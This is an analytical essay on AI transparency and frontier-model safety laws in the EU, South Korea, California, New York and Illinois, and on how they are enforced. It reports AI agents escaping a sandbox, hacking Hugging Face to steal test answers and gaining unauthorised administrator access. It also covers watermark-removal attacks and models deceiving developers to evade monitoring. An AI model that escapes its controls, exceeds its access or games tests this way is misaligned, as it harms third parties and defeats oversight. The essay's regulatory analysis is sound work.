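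If a student rewrites the 200-token answer and keeps only 40% of the neighbouring pairs of tokens, those 80 pairs still contribute 56 green tokens, and the other 120 contribute about 60 by chance. The total is about 116, which roughly one in 70 unmarked texts of that length would also reach. A university that used 116 as its threshold on 7,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them. The code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, partly because of misleading results like these.

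Watermarks in longer texts are more likely to remain detectable after paraphrasing. The Maryland researchers found that after people paraphrased watermarked text, their detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise it with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

Image watermarks usually survive compression and cropping, but a determined attacker can often defeat them. The winners of a 2024 competition removed about 96% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a tool that attacks a watermark without knowing how it works. After the attack, they could detect even the most resistant watermark they tested in only 43% of the images.

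Bontcheva and colleagues say that marks should withstand ordinary changes such as screenshots, paraphrasing, translation, and printing and scanning, but only as far as technically feasible. The code sets no maximum error rate, and companies may rely on their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. A detected mark is good evidence that a picture came from a particular company's system, but a missing mark is weak evidence that the picture wasn't made by AI, because someone may have removed the mark or used a model that never added one.

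### South Korea's notices and explanations

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, which affects matters such as loans, hiring and medical care. They must also label generated output. A hidden mark can be enough for a cartoon if the user also gets a notice, but a realistic fake needs a label that people can clearly recognise. The duty applies to companies that supply AI products and services, so a film studio that only uses an AI tool doesn't have to label its film.

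The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). Bad publicity would probably harm a large developer more than the fine would.

The Act also requires companies that supply high-impact AI to explain its results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. They must do so only as far as is technically feasible, an exception that American credit law doesn't have. A bank in Seoul that chose borrowers with a large language model could argue that nobody knows how to extract the model's real criteria. The regulator could reply that the bank can at least rerun an applicant's file with one detail changed to see whether the decision changes.

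## The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois

Users can learn from a label or notice that they are talking to a machine, but not whether the model behind it could help someone build a weapon. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, was the state's first attempt to deal with such dangers. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year.

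Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted the rules to rest on better evidence, and turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025.

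The report's approach is "trust but verify". The state has to rely on developers for information because they know far more about their models than any legislature does. But the report argues that outsiders need ways to check what companies say, citing the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about the harm cigarettes cause. It recommends that developers disclose their safety practices, that independent experts assess them, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that governments collect reports of accidents. It also favours legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. It considers training compute a useful measure for deciding which models a law should cover, but advises combining it with others.

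MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how, in July 2025, State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rebuilt a smaller bill around these findings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the new bill "very light-touch". SB 1047 would have required developers to take care to prevent disasters, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to explain how they try to do so. The new bill relies more on trust than on verification, because it gives outside researchers no protection and lost its audit requirement just before the final vote. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, although it still selects models by computing power, the approach he had criticised.

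### Who owes what under SB 53

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. *California SB 53* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, divides the duties between them as follows.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Added for large frontier developers |
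|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write it, publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Transparency report at release | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, other steps taken under the framework |
| Risks from internal use | None | Regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
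| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing further |
| Misleading statements | None about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | None about whether the company follows its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging, and a notice of employees' rights | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Fines | None under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |

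The last row means that a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells very little can train a frontier model without writing a safety framework. It must still report incidents, but SB 53's penalty clause does not apply to it if it fails to. The attorney general might instead try to enforce the duty through the state's Unfair Competition Law, as with the training-data law.

A framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and who inside the company ensures this happens. The company must also address models that only its own staff use, including the risk that such a model gets around its controls. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any topic. For example, a company that uses no outside testers can probably satisfy the topic on outside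 testing by saying so, much as it could under the Seoul commitments.

The company must follow its framework but can rewrite it, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The wording seems to let a company loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and disclose the change on 31 March.

The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these documents, but it must keep the full versions for five years. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable at the time, so an honest but careless claim could still break the law.

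### What counts as a catastrophe

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
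- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity, falls in share value, and information that people could get in much the same form from ordinary public sources. It also excludes harm that accumulates slowly. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 200 people in separate cases over a year, no single incident would reach the threshold, and bad advice isn't one of the three acts.

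Under California's law, a critical safety incident can be smaller than a catastrophe, but it usually has to hurt someone. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Catastrophic harm also counts. The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a model's weights are stolen but nobody is hurt, the developer therefore has five days to report the theft under the EU's code of practice, but may never have to report it in California. An earlier draft of the California bill also covered some dangerous events that had not yet harmed anyone.

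### Employees as a check

No auditor compares a company's published documents with what it does, so California relies heavily on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The Act does not protect them if they go to a journalist.

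If the company dismisses her, she can sue. She first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

Large developers must also offer a way to raise concerns anonymously, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their directors and officers at least every quarter. A director or officer accused in a report does not receive it.

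This part of the Act does not protect a salesman who happens to find falsified test results, although California's general whistleblower law still covers employees who report lawbreaking. The September 2025 amendments removed protection for contractors, which matters because they may do some of the testing.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two of them copied most of it. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, with different terms, in June 2025. The original act covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and signed those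 changes into law on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The changes replaced much of the original text with California's.

The table is based on the final versions of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three states define frontier models, large developers and catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, and all require an alert within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger.

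| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts universities' academic research | Models above 10^26 operations |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours after facts that support a reasonable belief |
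| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
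| Registration by large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The incident deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. For example, engineers might find logs on 1 March suggesting that a model has deceived them and disabled its monitoring, and an investigation might confirm this on 20 March. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by 4 March if the logs already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would make the report due by 4 April.

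New York also changed the framework duty slightly. A Californian framework describes how the company "approaches" each topic, while New York's must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it. This would give New York's attorney general a stronger case against a vague framework. New York's new office can write rules and may consider requiring further reports or publications, so it could tighten the law without new legislation. Large developers fund the office in proportionate shares. They must also register their main owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, or pay $1,000 for each day they fail to register.

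### Why only Illinois requires an audit

SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030. The Assembly committee's analysis of 11 September 2025 lists their removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". New York's reason for omitting audit requirements is less clear. Its 2026 rewrite followed California's text, which by then contained no audit requirement, and a matching law spared companies a second set of rules.

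In Illinois, audits appeared in some drafts and not others. The synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a Senate bill introduced that February, lists none. A House bill from the same session, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, included them, and so did SB 315 as enacted. Supporters argued that the reporting laws had left a gap. AnIntent quoted Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had also sponsored SB 53, as saying that "AI companies grade their own homework". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likewise presents the audit as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. Acting third may also have helped Illinois, since California and New York had already settled what companies must write and an audit was the obvious addition.

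The case against audits is that they cost money, expose secrets to outsiders and require skills that few firms have. To protect secrets, the Illinois law lets the developer ban note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, and firms have until 2028 to gain it. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but there are no such standards yet for AI safety.

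Independence is harder to ensure because the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient, as accountants do with the companies they audit.

An audit could reveal, for example, that outside testers had three days to test a model for biological risks when the developer's framework promises two weeks before every release. The auditor is entitled to the unredacted records and must report the deviation, the company's explanation for it and any recommendations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. In California, the same breach would probably become known only if an employee or the testers spoke up.

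However, the auditor checks only whether the developer has kept its commitments and does not assess safety, so a developer that promises little can pass by doing that little. Even the state may see only a redacted report, because the developer can make the usual redactions in the copy it shows to officials.

### Models below the threshold

All three laws rely on a threshold of 10^26 operations, which can miss advanced models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports a December 2026 statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some considerably fewer, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, not just more computing power.

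According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), the company's figure includes post-training. SB 53 also counts post-training, so the figure leaves out no post-training that could put the models over the law's threshold.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model below the frontier threshold, or to cover that model in their safety framework. They don't have to report incidents involving the model or send the state summaries of the risks from using it internally. The ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk also covers only frontier models, though consumer-protection law may still apply. Anthropic publishes system cards for its smaller models, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

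SB 53 still applies to Anthropic, because "most" implies that at least one 2026 model exceeded the threshold, and one such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer. A commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that its Mythos and Fable models are above the threshold. Anthropic therefore still needs a framework for its models above the threshold. The whistleblower section is broader than the rest of SB 53, since it covers danger from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, whatever its size. It protects an Anthropic safety researcher who reports her fear that a small Claude model could cause a catastrophe, even though the company has no duty to report on that model. In the EU, the duties of Article 55 would normally still apply to any of these models above 10^25 operations.

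Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than a company's call for rules that mainly burden its competitors.

Lowering the threshold would only delay the problem. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched with about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and with less than the lower threshold soon after.

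Earlier critics had worried that compute thresholds would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and expected it to capture about 15 models a year. Our World in Data puts the current record, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, so the moving threshold would now be about 9.4 × 10^25. That is almost the same as California's threshold and would miss nearly the same Claude models.

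So a fixed threshold for computing power can cover mediocre models that used it inefficiently and miss excellent ones that needed less. Outsiders also can't easily check how much computing power a model used, since about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for it, including many of the newest leading ones.

Defenders of compute thresholds have not claimed that the thresholds measure danger precisely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advises regulators to update them and to use other measures alongside them. Unlike tests of a model's abilities, thresholds can be applied before training begins. One possible replacement is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sees advantages in this measure but also several drawbacks. For example, it ignores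 reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could end up with very different abilities.

A better fix for SB 53 might be to keep using computing power to decide who counts as a frontier developer, but apply the reporting duties to all of that developer's most capable models. Anthropic would then have to report on an efficient Claude model because it is among the company's best, while a university with a small model would still have no reporting duties. Defining "most capable" would be harder than counting operations, but the companies covered already run the necessary tests.

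California can't quickly change which developers its law covers. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the EU threshold, but California legislators removed a clause that would have let the state's attorney general adjust the law's coverage. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and these take effect only if the legislature passes them. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which is difficult under the present threshold.

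### Objections from industry and from safety advocates

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade associations, opposed SB 53 outright in September 2025. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended, though some groups may not have had time to respond to that month's changes to the bill. Legislators' concessions give a good idea of what worried opponents. They dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and moved risk assessments of internally used models from public documents to confidential summaries.

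These changes address much of the complaint about cost and secrecy. A company with $200 million in revenue now has to disclose only about a page of basic facts about a new model, and a larger company can withhold its most sensitive findings from the public. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mostly added consistency and a penalty for noncompliance.

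A more lasting complaint is that state laws are multiplying. Levi and colleagues, who write for a law firm, describe an emerging patchwork, but the three frontier-model laws are very similar. A developer can write one framework detailed enough for New York, use it in all three states and report every incident within 72 hours. However, the three regulators may interpret the same wording differently, and only Illinois requires a yearly audit.

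Many in the industry would prefer a single federal law. At the Illinois signing in July, Governor JB Pritzker blamed Congress for failing to pass one, the Daily Herald reports. The state laws make some allowance for federal rules. California, for example, may accept incident reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires outside audits.

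Critics who find the laws too weak note that none of them sets a limit on acceptable risk or lets a state stop a release because a model is too dangerous. SB 53's supporters can reply that legislators don't yet know where to set such a limit, and that the reports will help them find out. This is persuasive for a first law, but it would be less so if the reports were too vague to learn from, or if the emergency office that received them did not share the most informative ones. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

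The fines are also small. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of a year's sales, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. A developer that stands to earn far more than $1 million from releasing a model a week early has little financial reason to wait for its safety tests. The total could be higher if a court counted each misleading statement or missed test as a separate violation, but SB 53 has no rule for counting violations.

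## How the frontier laws have been read and enforced

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety rules and makes it liable for breaking them, so someone has to decide what those rules mean. This question arose within six weeks of the law taking effect, about one line in a table OpenAI had published the year before.

### One line in a table

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers today, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

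The table lists the risk at each threshold in one column and the safeguards in another. At the High threshold for cybersecurity, the safeguards include strong security controls, protection against misuse when outsiders can use the model, and protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". This last safeguard addresses the risk that the model might act against OpenAI's intentions while the company's own staff are using it.

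OpenAI mentioned another condition in the risk column, long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It wrote that a model able to get around its sandbox or monitoring could undermine the company's control of all other risks "in conjunction with" this ability.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman called it the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is more guarded. It says OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached High, so the company applied that rating as a precaution. The model met the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, and solved 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. But it solved none of the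 challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks that Irregular, a security firm, conducted.

The card covers protection against criminals at length. For misalignment, OpenAI relied mainly on software that reviews its staff's use of the model after the fact. It conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, which assesses whether its protections are sufficient. In a note, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy.

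The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

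### Which reading fits the words

The wording favours the Midas Project's reading. Where OpenAI wanted to limit a safeguard, it put the limit in the safeguards column, as with "for external deployment". The line on misalignment is limited in this way to large-scale internal deployment, but it does not mention autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 LessWrong forum post, read the line as the Midas Project does long before the dispute, though it qualified that reading with "probably".

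OpenAI's best argument rests on how it selects safeguards. Under the framework, its staff first identify the plausible ways a risk could lead to severe harm in a particular deployment, then choose protections against each. The only misalignment risk in the High cybersecurity row involves long-range autonomy, so a model without that ability might need no protection against it. Another table gives OpenAI some support, because its entry for long-range autonomy can be read two ways. The entry lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response for any model rated High or Critical, which could mean every such model or only those that also have long-range autonomy.

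However, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI might make to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. This suggests that the company should make that claim in a Safeguards Report, with evidence, instead of using it as a reason not to write one.

The evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy was also thin, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for it. In its card, OpenAI reported "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and US government testers found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI also used two different standards of proof. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy without a reliable way to check.

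### Can a system card change the rules?

OpenAI may change its framework, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls a "living document". Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The note in the system card gave a justification but did not change the framework's text, which OpenAI promised to clarify in later versions.

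OpenAI did not need to amend its framework if the note only explained what the framework had always required, but if the note removed a duty, putting it in another document was probably not enough. The note also came too late to excuse any large-scale internal use before 5 February. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model.

SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. A court might interpret it in the company's favor, because judges are often reluctant to penalize someone for breaking an unclear rule. But that would reward vague drafting, since a company could wait to see what a new model can do and then choose the most convenient meaning. The state would probably also have to show that GPT-5.3-Codex exceeded SB 53's compute threshold.

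Other developers have also interpreted their own rules in their own favor. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two cases tracked by the Midas Project, one of which involves Google. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

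In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI promised not to deploy a model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

### Two documents instead of one

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary for the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

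| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own policy | Framework under SB 53 and public summary for the EU code |
| Models used internally | Covers significant agents that only staff use | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight |
| Misalignment safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity | Required for large-scale internal deployment | "Appropriate" measures, with none specified for the equivalent tier |
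| Top cybersecurity level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | Nearly the same definition, but no explicit duty to halt |

The new framework is broader in some respects. It has risk tiers for loss of control, and it covers any disaster large enough to count as a catastrophe under SB 53. The older document defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the new framework contains fewer specific commitments. A regulator can check whether a company halted development, but will find it much harder to prove that the company's safeguards were not "appropriate".

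Anthropic took the same approach earlier. According to Gallagher, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher considers the compliance framework much thinner because it defines levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them.

SB 53 still applies to the voluntary documents in a limited way. If OpenAI told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework when it wasn't, the attorney general could use the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

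### What OpenAI disclosed about the break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly in the week of 20 July (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). It said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The company promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers, and it filed an incident report with the European Commission.

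California's law probably did not require a report. Nobody was physically hurt, so the break-in could count as a critical safety incident only if a model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state could argue that the agents evaded OpenAI's controls during a test of their hacking skills, not one designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw is not deception. New York and Illinois will use nearly the same definition, so their shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped.

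### Had the models reached "Critical"?

Several safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. A model can reach this level in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
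- It devises and carries out a novel attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought that a plain reading put the models at the Critical level, but he acknowledged some room for dispute. The flaws they exploited may not have covered every severity, though that matters only for the first route to that level. The second route fits the break-in better, because nobody told the agents how to attack Hugging Face, and they chained several unknown flaws together over a weekend. OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was novel or the target well defended, since the framework defines neither term.

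When Nolan asked whether the models had reached Critical, OpenAI did not answer directly. It called the incident "unprecedented" and referred to its review. Either answer would have been useful to the public. If the models had reached Critical, OpenAI would have had to explain whether it had halted development, and if they hadn't, the public could have learned how much worse an attack would need to be to qualify as Critical.

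Read literally, the table requires OpenAI to halt only until it has "specified" suitable safeguards, so the company could resume once it had written the standard. Other parts of the framework are stricter and require sufficient safeguards during the development of any Critical model.

The February dispute also resumed. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity, and the agents had worked on their own for days, so the company could no longer cite a lack of long-range autonomy in its defense. Johnston asked, "where are the safeguards now". But by then OpenAI had adopted a different framework for SB 53, which did not contain the line he relied on. The case that OpenAI had breached the older framework was now much stronger, but that framework had lost its clearest link to the law.

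### California sues

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested models under strict control, in secure sandboxes and with constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

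According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one incident, agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, so the company may have had no duty to report most of these incidents. Californians learned the number from the lawsuit, although SB 53 was intended to make such information public.

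Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. Johnson asked OpenAI for comment, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) appeared the same day without a reply. OpenAI's July statement to Nolan addressed the break-in, not these accusations.

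The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Breaches of SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes. But the state could win without SB 53, because Bonta can sue over statements that were likely to deceive people without proving that they concerned catastrophic risk or that OpenAI broke its framework. The Unfair Competition Law also has no exemption like SB 53's for reasonable statements made in good faith.

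The nuisance claim goes further because it concerns the testing itself. A court that finds a public nuisance can order the company to remove the danger. That could require stronger sandboxes or closer monitoring, regardless of what OpenAI promised in its own documents.

The drawback of the Unfair Competition Law is that its fines are only $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one. The state might easily reach that number if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. OpenAI's best defence against the charge that its statements were misleading may be that it described its usual precautions and never guaranteed that they would work. Its Frontier Governance Framework, for example, states that the company runs models in sandboxes with outside connections restricted "by default". Whether that was misleading depends partly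 on how often the tests departed from the default.

Four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business four days earlier, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Private groups can't seek SB 53's penalties, so they have to sue under another law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other reported incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

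### Models that only staff use

SB 53's public report and the EU's model report both centre on a model's release, but the main model in the break-in was internal. For internal models, California relies mainly on confidential risk summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. The office may therefore have known about weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring well before July, but the public can't find out whether it did. The office's first yearly report on critical safety incidents is not due until 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information.

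In its February system card, OpenAI volunteered more about internal use than SB 53 required. It disclosed that its monitoring worked after the fact and so could not prevent harm, and that it had no good test of long-range autonomy. Five months later, OpenAI learned of an attack by its own agents only when Hugging Face told it. The card covered the monitoring of staff's coding work, which may have differed from the monitoring in the July tests, but it identified the right kind of weakness. Nobody outside the company could make it fix that weakness before continuing to use the model.

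California could ask for similar facts in every confidential summary, including whether monitoring can stop a model while it is acting and how often the company has lost control of one. A public version could give the number of incidents without describing the methods. It is reasonable to keep the details secret, since an account of how agents escaped might help an attacker or teach a future model to escape, but the number alone seems unlikely to do either.

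In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) give another reason to look inside companies. They warn that AI may eventually automate AI research completely, with each model helping to build a better one. A company could then develop several generations of models before releasing any, and a report published at release would describe risks that its staff had already been taking for months.

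### Who checks the checkers?

Singer and colleagues, in advice published in November 2026, defend SB 53's "trust but verify" approach. They identify three early choices that will shape how well it works: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should pick out the serious incident reports. They also want California to increase the number of people who can evaluate models and to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

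How much detail California requires in company frameworks may matter most, because the newer ones commit companies to little. If the state accepts a framework that refers mainly to "appropriate" measures, its attorney general will have few commitments to enforce. But companies may complain that the state is choosing their safety policy if it demands specific safeguards and triggers. One compromise would be to let each company choose its safeguards but require it to state when each applies, in terms an outsider could check.

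SB 53 has no regular procedure for checking whether a company follows its framework. In February, OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, tested the model and judged the results. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but company leaders can reject them, with oversight from a board committee. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a company releases a model. The attorney general can investigate afterwards, but Bonta's complaint suggests that this may be slow when a company resists.

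An auditor of the kind Illinois will require could have settled some of the facts. It could have asked how widely OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex, read the internal test results and recorded that the company had no adequate misalignment safeguards report. It would have reported the apparent breach alongside OpenAI's explanation. This would not have settled the argument about the wording, but the public would have learned of it from someone with access to the evidence.

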